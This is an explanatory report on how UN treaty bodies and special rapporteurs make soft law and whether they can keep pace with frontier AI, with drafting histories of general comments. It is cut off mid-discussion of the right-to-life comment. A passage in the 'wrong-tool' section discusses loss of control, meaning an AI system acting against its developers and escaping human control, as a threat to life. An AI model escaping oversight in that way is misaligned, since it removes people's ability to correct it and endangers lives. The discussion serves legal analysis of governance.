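# Can UN human rights bodies keep pace with AI? The record of treaty bodies, special rapporteurs and expert mechanisms

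## The UN human rights bodies and how they adopt a text

The United Nations human rights bodies are the committees, individual experts and offices that monitor how governments meet their human rights obligations. Most of them work in Geneva. They draw on treaties that states negotiated after the Second World War. The best known are two Covenants adopted in 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights including free speech, privacy and a fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers areas including work, health and education.

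The treaties bind the states that join them, but their wording is short and old. The UN bodies do much of the work of interpreting what a right to privacy written in 1966 means for a wiretap, a data broker or a face-recognition camera. Their texts are mostly not binding and often take years to write. Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because the most capable systems change within months. Whether the bodies can follow such systems as they develop, or can only set norms afterwards, depends first on who the experts are and how they produce a text.

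### Who sits on them, and who pays

The treaty bodies are ten committees of independent experts, each of which monitors one human rights treaty. Nine were created by treaty. A UN council of states set up the other, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, by resolution in 1985, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Core Functions and Activities of the UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. States nominate and elect the members for four-year terms, with half the seats up for election every two years. When OHCHR, the UN's human rights secretariat, compared the committees in its *Report on the working methods of the human rights treaty bodies* (2010), they had between 10 and 25 members each. Most of the treaties put no limit on re-election, and some members had served for long unbroken periods.

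The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is the most important committee in what follows. Its 18 members serve in a personal capacity, not for their governments. By November 2026, 175 states had joined the Covenant and 116 had also accepted the Committee's power to hear complaints from individuals, according to a UN press release that Makiwa (2026) reprinted for a Zimbabwean lawyers' group in *Freedom of Association Does Not Require State Authorisation*.

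The Covenant entitles committee members to a fee on terms set by the UN General Assembly, which cut it to a symbolic one dollar a year in 2002. The UN also covers their travel and a daily allowance during sessions. Members therefore work part-time, in sessions of a few weeks, and usually have another job as a professor, judge or lawyer. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *Rules of procedure of the Human Rights Committee* (2021), the committee normally holds three sessions a year. The UN's cash shortage has cut that to two, according to the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee* (2025), and the Committee against Torture lost five weeks of meetings in a single reporting year, according to UN Geneva (2026).

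The Human Rights Council creates the special procedures. It is easily confused with the Human Rights Committee, but the Council consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, while the Committee consists of 18 individuals. The Council establishes each mandate by resolution, on a theme (such as privacy, freedom of expression or extreme poverty) or on a country, and appoints an expert to fill it. Most mandates belong to one person, called a special rapporteur or independent expert, and some belong to a working group of five. At the end of 2023 there were 81 mandate holders, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Facts and figures with regard to the special procedures in 2023* (2024). They are not UN staff and receive no pay. The UN funds some of their travel and lends them staff, and many seek further support elsewhere. The list of outside support they received in 2023 fills about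 a dozen pages of the same document.

Expert mechanisms are standing groups that study questions for the Council. The best known is the Advisory Committee, whose 18 members the Council elects from governments' nominees. It normally meets for no more than ten working days a year and cannot pass resolutions. It works at the Council's direction, so it can propose a study of a technology but cannot begin one without the Council's approval.

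The salaried civil servants of the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) support all of these bodies, including the committees and the rapporteurs. They also write OHCHR's own reports, often because the Council has requested one in a resolution. The High Commissioner, Volker Türk, opened the Council's June 2026 session with a survey of human rights around the world. The Council considered more than 60 reports in that three-week session, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

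### What they issue, and what it is worth in law

Concluding observations are one of the three main kinds of text that the treaty bodies adopt. States must report periodically on how they apply a treaty. The treaty's committee questions a delegation from the state and then publishes its observations, which set out findings and recommendations for that state. In March 2026, the Human Rights Committee published findings on five countries, including Andorra. Andorra had told the Committee that its penal code's ban on abortion was not applied in practice, but the Committee was still concerned that the ban remained in force and led women to travel abroad, according to Scoop's *UN Human Rights Committee Publishes Findings* (2026).

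A committee's decision on an individual complaint is called its Views. In one recent example, a committee found that Bulgarian courts' refusals to register an ethnic Macedonian rights organisation were unclear and excessively formalistic, according to Scoop's *Bulgaria Violated Freedom Of Association*.

In a general comment, a committee tells every state that has joined the treaty how it interprets an article, or how the treaty applies to a theme that cuts across several articles. General comments have grown longer and more complex, and a committee can revise or replace one as new developments emerge. Committees can also write them jointly, according to the training site of the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an organisation that supports human rights defenders. Some committees also issue short statements on current events. The committees on torture and on discrimination against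 women have long had the power to open a confidential inquiry into grave or systematic violations, unless the state concerned has opted out.

These texts, which lawyers call soft law, are not binding in the way that the treaty is. They still carry more weight than ordinary advice, partly because the committee that wrote a general comment goes on to apply it. The Human Rights Committee's 2010 reporting guidelines required states to take its general comments into account in their first reports, and the Committee applies the same interpretations when it considers complaints.

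Courts can also add to the authority of a committee's interpretations. In the *Diallo* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, said that it should give great weight to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations, though it did not consider itself bound to follow them. In the essay *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, a former member of the Committee cites *Diallo* to support the view that members contribute most by elaborating the rights credibly and professionally in Views and general comments. If that is right, the authority of a general comment depends on the care that goes into it, and a committee that wrote faster by consulting less would lose some of that authority.

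The status of Views is more contested. The UN's position is that a state that accepts the complaints procedure is legally obliged to comply with them in good faith, but many governments treat them as recommendations. The experts have long worried about this. At a 2007 meeting, some warned that the Human Rights Council should not get the chance to undermine the legal validity of their findings, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Discusses Its Working Methods* (2007).

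### From proposal to general comment

The Human Rights Committee's newest general comment, No. 38, illustrates the procedure. It interprets article 22 of the Covenant, on freedom of association, which is the right to form and join groups such as trade unions, parties and charities. In *UN Issues Progressive New Guidance on Freedom of Association*, Marquez (2026) called it the Committee's first authoritative guidance on that article.

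Under rule 76, the Chair invites members to propose topics, and the Committee picks one and appoints one or more members as rapporteur to prepare the text. (These rapporteurs are committee members, not the Council's special rapporteurs.) Governments and campaigners have no formal vote on the topic, so an outside group has to persuade members that a topic deserves their time. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an advocacy group, began doing this in 2023 with allied organisations. It published a compilation of UN case law on article 22 that a drafter could use, and a year later an article arguing for a general comment, as ICNL's *General Comment No. 38 on the Right to Freedom of Association* (2023) records. The Committee made its decision at the session that ended on 17 July 2025. It is hard to say how much the campaign influenced that decision, since violations of article 22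 were also appearing in the Committee's ordinary cases.

The rapporteur was Hélène Tigroudja. On 29 October 2025 the Committee published a call for inputs, with a concept note listing the areas on which it wanted help, including trade unions, which also fall under the other Covenant. The note, available as the CCPR Centre's *Draft OG No. 38 (Article 22 of the ICCPR)*, quoted a 2019 joint statement in which the two Covenants' committees agreed on how their provisions overlap. Drafters often rely on such material because a committee loses credibility if it contradicts itself or other committees.

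The next step was the first reading, in which the Committee goes through the rapporteur's draft, makes any changes its members want and provisionally approves it. The Committee finished this reading in March 2026 and then released the text for comment, as UN Geneva (2026) reported. Stakeholders, including states, UN agencies, regional human rights bodies, trade unions and civil society groups, could submit comments by 30 June, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2026).

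Some of the replies are close to line editing. The human rights office (ODIHR) of the OSCE, a security organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states, had already answered the call for inputs in December. Its *Note on the Draft CCPR General Comment No. 38 on Article 22* (2026) then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, with proposed wording in bold. ODIHR thought the passage on online technology too thin and asked the Committee to specify that article 22 protects associations whatever technology they use to form, organise or operate. It also asked for a clear statement that unregistered groups are protected.

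According to Marquez, the final text applies article 22 equally offline and online and forbids states to punish people merely for joining an unregistered association. This matches the submission fairly well, but the draft already leaned the same way on registration and other groups were pressing similar points, so nobody could attribute the wording to one submission.

After the comments comes a second reading, and then the Committee considers formal adoption. The UN released General Comment 38 on 19 November 2026.

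Translation and scheduling take up much of the time needed to adopt a general comment. Every draft must be translated into the Committee's working languages before members can adopt it, and the secretariat tries to send out session documents six weeks ahead. The Committee can split into two chambers to examine state reports or complaints, but the rules don't provide for this with general comments, so these compete for time in full session. The rules do allow for urgency. A majority of members can demand a special session, which needs only 18 days' notice, and the Committee can ask a state for a special report when a situation requires immediate attention. But a general comment would still need two readings with a consultation between them.

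Other committees follow similar procedures. The United Nations' *Consultation process for the elaboration of treaty body general comments* (2015) compared the eight committees that had issued general comments by then. All eight required the full committee or its officers to decide formally to begin, and gave the drafting to a working group or to one or two rapporteurs. Some asked OHCHR, other UN agencies or outside consultants to write the first version. Six held a public discussion on the subject, usually as the first step, and six had posted drafts online. The General Assembly had encouraged the committees to align these practices and to consult states in particular. The UN secretariat then suggested a model procedure in which each committee would consider states' input "as appropriate", which leaves the experts to decide how to use it.

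### Where consensus comes in

States comment on a draft general comment, but the experts on the committee decide whether to adopt it. The Human Rights Committee's rules require only a majority of the members present. Twelve of its 18 members make a quorum, so seven votes could in principle be enough to adopt a general comment. A tie defeats the proposal.

In practice the members try for consensus, adopting a text without a vote if no one objects. At its first session, the UN Human Rights Committee added a footnote to its voting rule, recording that members generally felt they should attempt consensus before voting, as long as this did not "unduly delay" the work. Under the same footnote, the Chair may put a proposal to a vote at any time and must do so if any member asks, so a single member can prolong the discussion but cannot veto a text.

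Committee members rarely seem to want formal procedures for resolving deadlock. OHCHR's 2010 comparison found that most committees had copied the detailed deadlock rules of the UN's political bodies but hardly ever used them, while two had adopted shorter rules suited to working by consensus. The Human Rights Committee sought consensus on its general comment on fair trial. In July 2007, at the second reading, members were working from a fifth revision of the text and spent the end of an afternoon on the last issues preventing agreement.

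Seeking consensus takes some time and probably weakens the wording somewhat, since the easiest way to satisfy a doubter is to soften the sentence. But a text that all the members accept is harder for a government to dismiss as the opinion of a faction. Majority voting is already the rule, so the habit could change without any treaty amendment, and a unanimity requirement cannot be the reason if a committee is slow to adopt a text on AI.

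A special rapporteur's report goes through a much simpler process. One expert chooses a theme within the mandate, usually calls for submissions, drafts the report with help from OHCHR staff and whatever outside support is available, and signs it, without readings or a vote. The calendar of the Council or the General Assembly sets the deadline, and the rapporteur presents the report in person to that body. States can and do criticise it there, but they don't adopt it and can't amend it. Rapporteurs can also write directly to a government or company about a particular case. This makes them by far the quickest of the expert bodies. But a report carries only its author's authority, which varies, and the next holder of the mandate may see the subject differently.

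The Human Rights Council is a political body. Its members are governments, which negotiate resolutions line by line and often adopt them by consensus. Consensus in the Council differs from consensus in a treaty body because those who choose not to object are delegates following their governments' instructions. Any member can call for a vote, which is decided by a simple majority. A Council resolution is no more binding than a general comment, but it shows what governments were willing to accept. It can also create a mandate or commission a study for the wider UN human rights system, which a treaty body cannot do.

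### Three kinds of delay

People who call the UN slow tend to mean three delays at once. The agenda lag is the time from when a problem becomes visible to when a body decides to write about it. The drafting lag runs from that decision to the adoption of the text. The uptake lag runs from adoption to when states, courts, regulators or companies use the text.

General Comment 38 has a drafting lag of about 16 months, from the decision in July 2025 to the release in November 2026. Its agenda lag depends on the starting date. Lipott (2026), in *Sixty Years on, UN Is Finally Interpreting Freedom of Association*, counted from 1966 and noted that the permitted grounds for restricting the right had stayed fluid ever since. That is a fair complaint about the treaty article as a whole, but the laws that most alarmed Lipott are newer. They brand groups with foreign funding as "foreign agents" and have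 spread from a handful of states to dozens. Counting from the campaign of 2023 gives an agenda lag of about two years. Any figure for this lag includes a judgment about when a reasonable observer should have noticed the problem, and that judgment deserves checking.

The uptake lag has barely begun. Within two days of the release, the Zimbabwean lawyers' group was comparing the new text with Zimbabwe's recent law on voluntary organisations, but the lag ends only when a court or government acts on the text.

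### Frontier AI, and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text and other data, and the models can write, program, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a text about "current systems" becomes outdated as models improve. Private companies build nearly all of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and several firms in China.

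Companies cannot join human rights treaties and have no obligations under them, so a treaty body has to act through states. The Human Rights Committee has held since a 2004 general comment that governments must also protect people against abuses by private persons and entities. For AI, that would mean regulating developers. But a committee can only review states that have joined its treaty. The United States has joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China has joined the economic and social Covenant but has not ratified the civil and political one, which it signed in 1998. The Human Rights Committee can therefore question the United States about what American AI companies do to privacy or free expression, but it has no standing to review China on the same subject.

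## Theoretical arguments: does a slow rule-maker fail when technology moves fast?

A general comment that takes 16 months to write, as No. 38 did, will be out of date when it is published if it describes particular AI models. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some think that slow institutions lose control of a technology almost by definition. Others reply that the old treaties already cover most of what is new, or that people listen to the committees because their procedure is slow. Still others think speed is a minor issue, because the committees address states and have little influence over the companies that build frontier AI. Much of this disagreement depends on facts that could be checked.

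### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The phrase "pacing problem" is most closely associated with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he defined it as what happens when a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, starts from the stronger premise that technology has sped up while oversight has slowed down. If that is right, the gap would grow even if technology advanced at a steady rate.

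Marchant uses nanotechnology as a cautionary example. Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it. Fifteen years later the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

Marchant's remedy is soft law, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, which is quicker to write and easier to abandon if it doesn't work. The UN bodies' texts are already soft law, so they should be part of this remedy. A general comment needs no parliamentary approval or ratification. But it goes through two readings, a public consultation and translation, which give it some of the slowness of legislation without the legal force. Treaty bodies therefore lose much of the flexibility that Marchant likes about soft law.

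Marchant doesn't claim that soft law works by itself. He and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programs on AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The more effective programs stood out for having a credible indirect means of enforcement and being seen as legitimate. Stem cell research has both, since the top journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. The treaty bodies have a fair amount of legitimacy but little indirect enforcement comparable to that of the journals.

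The Collingridge dilemma is an older and different problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that when a technology is young enough to control, society knows too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then hospitals, banks and government offices may have built their work around the technology.

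A faster committee would still face this problem. If the Human Rights Committee could write a general comment in a month, it could publish on each new kind of AI system when people knew least about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

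*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma made control hopeless, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He wanted decisions to be easy to correct, which he called corrigibility. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so they never depend on one, and to manage how entrenched a technology becomes.

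Under this advice, a UN committee would write a short, provisional text and expect to revise it, rather than polish one in the hope that it will last for decades. Committees can revise their general comments, but they don't often do so. The Human Rights Committee's general comment on privacy dates from 1988 and is still in place.

Testing the structural argument requires three dates for each technology: when the harm became visible, when the UN body wrote about it, and when changing course became expensive. If the texts regularly came after the third date and had no effect, the argument holds up well. A late text that still changed an established practice would weaken it. An early text that everyone ignored would suggest that timing was never the main obstacle. The third date will be the hardest to establish, since firms have an incentive to overstate the cost of any change.

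### Treaties as living instruments

The committees may not need to write anything new. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights described the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. The UN committees treat their own treaties in much the same way. On this view, a duty to protect privacy covers face-recognition cameras without an amendment to the treaty.

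*How far can you go?* (Shany, 2025) explains why interpreters can legitimately apply human rights treaties to new threats, and the limits on doing so. Yuval Shany is an Israeli law professor, a former member of the Human Rights Committee and lead author of its general comment on the right to life. He argues that an interpreter can draw on the words the states agreed, what the drafters intended, and what the member states can legitimately expect of the treaty today. Governments that sign a border treaty mostly want predictability, so interpreters stay close to the original bargain. Human rights treaties are more like constitutions, with no end date and elastic words such as "arbitrary" and "inhuman treatment". It is reasonable to assume that their drafters meant to protect people from later threats as well as the abuses they had in mind at the time.

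On this basis, interpreters have extended the right to equality to cover sexual orientation, the right to privacy in the home to cover air pollution and forced eviction, and freedom of conscience to cover refusal of military service. They have few alternatives, because states have not concluded a major global human rights treaty since 2006.

The easiest provision to apply to new technology is article 19 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects expression through a list of media that ends with "any other media". In 2011 Frank La Rue, then the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, reasoned that the drafters had deliberately left room for future technologies, so the article covered the internet. Shany sees no problem with this reading. Television was still fairly new in 1966, and the drafters must have expected similar inventions to follow.

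Privacy shows how a broad right can shape detailed rules. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes human rights law as the accepted basis for most privacy legislation. The EU's data protection regulation, for instance, rests on a right in the EU's charter that is an aspect of the privacy right in earlier treaties. The 1988 general comment on privacy already required states to regulate by law the personal information that public authorities and private bodies hold on computers and in data banks. Nearly four decades later, that requirement still applies quite naturally to a company collecting training data for a language model. But legislators wrote the usable detail. A regulator can't learn from the general comment whether scraping a public web page counts, or what to do about a model that has memorised somebody's address.

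Shany's limit separates applying an old rule to new facts, which courts do every day, from reading a new right into an old text. He thinks a right to have a human make important decisions about you would largely be a new right. Replacing an official with an algorithm doesn't necessarily intrude further into private life. People object to losing their dignity and any chance to take part in the decision, and the privacy article was not written with either in mind. He doubts that the drafters of any human rights treaty foresaw a need to regulate how people interact with AI systems.

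He also worries about "mega-human rights". Privacy now covers police searches, reputation, reproductive choices, pollution and personal data. A right that broad gives little guidance to those who must obey it, and a single rapporteur can hardly monitor it all.

*The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025), a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, concludes that existing rights protect many but not all of the interests that AI affects. Non-discrimination clearly applies to a biased hiring system, for example, but the law doesn't settle which measure of fairness to use or how to test for disparities. There is no general right to transparency, only parts of other rights, such as the right to a fair hearing. Expectations that the UN human rights institutions would steer AI policy remain "largely unmet", Shany writes. In a comment for the University of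 Oxford (2025), he described legal protections as "stuck in the past".

A general comment that sets out principles and names no technology will age slowly, but perhaps partly because it never specified exactly what anyone should do. Vagueness can also be a sign that negotiators failed to agree. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. Its official commentary presents the general wording as a deliberate choice that allows flexible application, but people involved in the negotiations told Shany that the drafters had considered a detailed list of rights and dropped it as politically unfeasible.

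Another problem is that those who want to avoid admitting a legal gap tend to insist that the existing treaties are sufficient. This makes a new treaty less likely and leaves even more to interpretation.

If the living-instrument argument is right, a court or regulator should be able to apply an existing general comment to an AI system and reach a definite answer, and different readers should reach roughly the same one. Those readers may come to include engineers, since *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which pilots a method for testing language models against human rights, treats general comments as authoritative interpretations of the treaties. The argument would be weaker if the committees had to keep writing a new text for every technology, or if courts declined to use the old ones.

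One small sign of this reluctance comes from Europe. In the *Schufa* case, about a credit-scoring agency, an adviser to the EU's top court linked protection from automated decisions to the EU's charter of rights, but the court's judgment did not mention the charter. Shany suspects the judges doubted that the charter covered such protection. This is weak evidence, because the court could decide the case on the data protection regulation alone.

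### Does the slow procedure earn authority?

Non-binding texts depend on persuasion. According to the legitimacy argument, consultation and consensus are slow but make these texts persuasive, because governments have had a chance to object and a court can cite the result without appearing to adopt one expert's opinion.

This argument has some merit. Marchant's survey also found that perceived legitimacy makes soft law more effective. Shany observes that states will tolerate interpretations they dislike but may reject those they consider illegitimate, and that fear of backlash keeps judges from stretching treaties too far.

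But it is less clear that time is what matters. In the white paper, Shany argues that the more democratic the process is, the stronger the case for everyone, including companies, to follow the result. He therefore prefers that new norms on AI come from representative bodies rather than judges and experts. This is awkward for the treaty bodies, which are committees of experts however long they consult. Some participants in the consultations he held with four research centres would rather build gradually on existing law through court rulings and academic work, although letting experts make law also raises worries about democracy.

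Genus and Stirling give another reason not to equate consultation with influence. Critics of public engagement in science policy have found that much of it stays at the margins while others make the key decisions elsewhere. Inviting comments can also reinforce a choice the organisers have already made. The number of submissions on a draft general comment is therefore weak evidence of how much they shaped it.

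The history that Shany recounts also weakens the link between slow drafting and authority. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has had as much influence as any non-binding text. Private groups had circulated drafts since 1940, but governments negotiated the Declaration between 1946 and 1948, which is only somewhat longer than General Comment 38 took. The binding Covenants followed 18 years later.

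John Ruggie's work on business and human rights, as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, followed a similar course. He built agreement on a set of principles in 2008, which became the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They influenced a 2024 EU directive requiring large companies to look for human rights harms in their operations, but efforts to turn the principles into a binding treaty have failed so far. In both cases most of the delay came after adoption, so faster drafting would have done little to shorten it.

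If courts and governments use long-consulted general comments much more than rapporteurs' reports written in a few months, that would support the legitimacy argument, and about equal use would weaken it. Other factors could also affect use. Committees probably spend longest on contentious subjects, which courts might cite often and governments might resist however long the drafting took. A general comment also has the backing of a committee rather than a single rapporteur. The best evidence would come from comparing a text that a committee produced quickly under pressure with its usual output on a similar subject.

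### The wrong-tool objection

These arguments assume that a good, timely text would reach the people who decide what an AI system does. But the treaties don't bind companies, and the Guiding Principles only ask them to respect human rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that this leaves each company legally free to decide how far to go. *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law* (Shany, 2025) describes this as part of a "problem of fit" between law about governments and a digital world that companies run.

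Enforcement is also poorly suited to AI. It relies mainly on individual victims bringing complaints, which Shany considers largely ineffective where the harm is spread across many people and hidden inside an opaque system. A loan applicant whom an algorithm ranked lower may never know there was anything to complain about.

Access is probably the more serious difficulty with frontier AI. A treaty body relies on what states report and campaigners send in. It has no power to inspect a model or demand a developer's test results, and a government that hasn't asked for those results can't pass them on. Many of the choices that matter are design choices made inside companies, the kind the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig had in mind when he argued that a technology's architecture regulates behaviour.

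*The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) considers an older and broader version of the objection, that human rights law is weakly enforced and does little about the structures that produce injustice. Companies can also co-opt the law by adopting a few indicators, treating good scores as compliance and ending up supervising themselves. Su still thought the law useful because it offers settled definitions of disputed terms such as equality. It also gives countries a common standard, so companies gain less by moving to the most permissive country. However, Su was writing about sentencing software and hiring tools, when general AI looked far off.

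Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways that people cannot stop, is a harder case. A procedure built around individual complaints helps little, because there is no victim before control is lost and, in the worst case, nobody left to complain afterwards.

Druzin and colleagues have the most developed reply. A state's duty not to kill people arbitrarily covers only AI that the state itself builds or uses. But states must also protect life from threats, whatever their source. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters, and the Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life extends it to disease and environmental damage, so it would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control. The duty to protect life includes harm that starts in one country and kills people in another.

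The threat does not have to be imminent either. General Comment No. 36 requires states to act with due diligence on "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. To set out what a state must do, the paper draws on the European Court's cases on dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs, where governments had to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision.

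Others have reached similar conclusions with shorter arguments. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) uses the Covenant's articles on life and on security of person to derive a human right to protection from catastrophic AI harm. *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* treats governments' obligation to actively regulate private business as part of a broader development in the law. OHCHR moved in the same direction in June 2026 by recommending supervisors with the power to require independent audits of high-risk AI, according to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

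The argument is weakest on uncertainty. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. General Comment 36 endorses a precautionary approach for the environment and climate change, but extending it to AI is Druzin and colleagues' own proposal. In a case about police protection, the European Court applied a much stricter test, requiring a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person.

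Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis would wait until regulators know more, because they see the benefits of AI as certain and the existential risk as speculative. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that regulators know too little about a technology while it is new. Druzin and colleagues answer that regulators could not reverse the harm from waiting if that harm were extinction. They note that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

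Their use of *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) looks too optimistic. People from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained about rising seas, and the Committee was willing to consider threats to life 10 to 15 years away. But it found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islanders. It did find violations of the rights to home and family life and to culture. A government with any AI safety programme could make the same defence.

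The argument is stronger on foreseeability. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the expert panel for the report by Bengio and colleagues, which covers severe but uncertain risks. Those governments would find it hard to say later that nobody could have foreseen these risks.

While drafting General Comment 36, Shany said that states must address the causes of a threat to life, because otherwise they are closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. He has since warned against stretching treaties to cover AI. The two positions are consistent, because his warning concerns interests that the treaties' drafters never considered, and they did consider the protection of life. By his test, loss of control over AI should be easier to bring under existing law than algorithmic transparency, although it sounds much more exotic.

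Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take, so a state that accepted the duty would still not know which models to test or what result should stop a release. A part-time committee of lawyers would need a lot of technical help to answer those questions. Druzin and colleagues also hope that campaigners will bring cases, as climate activists have done, but the United States has not accepted the Human Rights Committee's power to hear individual complaints, so the Committee could not hear such a case against it.

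The wrong-tool objection predicts that UN texts will have more effect on what governments do themselves, such as police surveillance or automated welfare decisions, than on what companies build, however quickly the texts appear. Evidence against it would include a government imposing duties on AI developers and citing its human rights obligations as a reason, or a committee obtaining substantive information about a frontier model through a state's report and the state then acting on the committee's recommendation. If neither ever happens, drafting general comments in half the time would make little difference to frontier AI, though it might still help people whose own governments use AI on them.

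## Drafting histories: how long general comments have taken

Committees usually lose more time before they start writing a general comment than they do reaching consensus on the text. The need for consensus does slow some texts, because experts from very different legal traditions have to accept the same sentences. Once writing has started, a shortage of meeting hours and technical knowledge seems to delay committees at least as much as disagreement does.

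### Seven texts and their dates

The table below gives the agenda lag and drafting lag for seven texts. Where no clear decision date is available, the drafting lag starts from the first draft or first public step.

| Text | Problem visible | Drafting begins | Adoption | Agenda lag | Drafting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Comment 15, right to water (Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights) | 1977 | late 2001 | November 2002 | about 24 years | about 1 year |
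| General Comment 2, duty to prevent torture (Committee against Torture) | November 2000 | 2003 | November 2007 | about 3 years | about 4 years |
| General Comment 36, right to life (Human Rights Committee) | April 2013, for autonomous weapons only | March 2015 | October 2018 | about 2 years | 43 months |
| General Comment 37, peaceful assembly (Human Rights Committee) | about 2014 | October 2018 | July 2020 | about 4 years | 21 months |
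| General Recommendation 36, racial profiling (Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination) | about 2011, for algorithms only | November 2017 | November 2020 | about 6 years | about 3 years |
| General Comment 25, children and the digital environment (Committee on the Rights of the Child) | about 2012 | March 2019 | February 2021 | about 7 years | 23 months |
| General Comment 38, freedom of association (Human Rights Committee) | October 2018 | July 2025 | November 2026 | nearly 7 years | 16 months |

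The median drafting lag is 23 months, and the median agenda lag is about six years. The agenda lag is longer than the drafting lag in five of the seven cases.

Some of the starting dates need justification. A UN conference at Mar del Plata, Argentina, declared in 1977 that all peoples had a right to drinking water, so the water text has a long agenda lag by almost any count. The right to life already had general comments from the early 1980s, so for General Comment 36 the table counts only from April 2013, when Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned the Human Rights Council about weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. For profiling, the table counts from when police in California began trying out software that predicts where crime will happen.

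Philip Jaffé, a member of the Committee on the Rights of the Child, told a panel that children's digital rights had been on the Committee's radar since about 2012, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Delivering children’s rights in the digital world* (2021). The Committee held a discussion day on the subject in 2014 but did not publish a concept note until March 2019.

For freedom of association, the time in the table is counted from before the 2023 campaign, because several members of the Human Rights Committee were already asking for a text on article 22 in October 2018, according to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3561st meeting* (2018). The text followed eight years later.

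### The right to life, one paragraph at a time

The Human Rights Committee took 43 months to produce General Comment 36. In March 2015 it decided to write the comment, and that July it held a half-day discussion. The first reading then lasted until July 2017. States had until 6 October 2017 to send observations, according to the International Law Blog's *The UK and the Right to Life* (2017). The second reading ran from that month until October 2018. The two readings took three years in total, and the written consultation on the draft took about three months.

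The readings were slow because the Committee edits in full session, line by line. In about three hours on 3 April 2018, members finished a paragraph on suicide and assisted dying and another on private security companies, and nearly finished one on new weapons, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018). They debated whether to call a dying patient's pain "severe" or "unbearable". Olivier de Frouville, a French member, eventually asked his colleagues to discuss the ideas and leave the linguistic details alone.

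At that pace, a single reading of a text of about 70 paragraphs takes about 25 meetings. The Committee moved much faster when the rapporteurs had rewritten the text between meetings. On 12 July 2016 it provisionally adopted eight paragraphs before the mid-morning break. How fast a general comment progresses therefore probably depends largely on how much unpaid work the rapporteur can do between meetings.

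The paragraph on new weapons had been open for almost two years by April 2018. In July 2016 members could not agree on its last sentence, which concerned "lethal autonomous robotics", so Yuval Shany, the rapporteur, put it in square brackets, which UN drafters use for disputed wording, and the Committee moved on. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016), he also added a mention of peacetime because police in Dallas had used a robot the week before to deliver the bomb that killed a man who had murdered five officers.

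When members came back to the paragraph, they had many submissions to consider. Some governments argued that weapons belonged under the law of war and were outside the Committee's remit. Others wanted the last sentence deleted. By contrast, one proposal was to say that states should never deploy fully autonomous weapons.

Shany opposed a ban. He said that machines lack compassion, but also the fear and hatred that lead to some war crimes. De Frouville wanted to say little in the paragraph, because the Committee had no experience of the subject. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, thought a general comment should codify existing case law and avoid setting new standards. Christof Heyns, who had left his post as special rapporteur and joined the Committee, replied that the text had to stay relevant for 10 or 20 years. He accepted that a complete ban would not win consensus, but thought merely raising concerns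 would leave the question unresolved.

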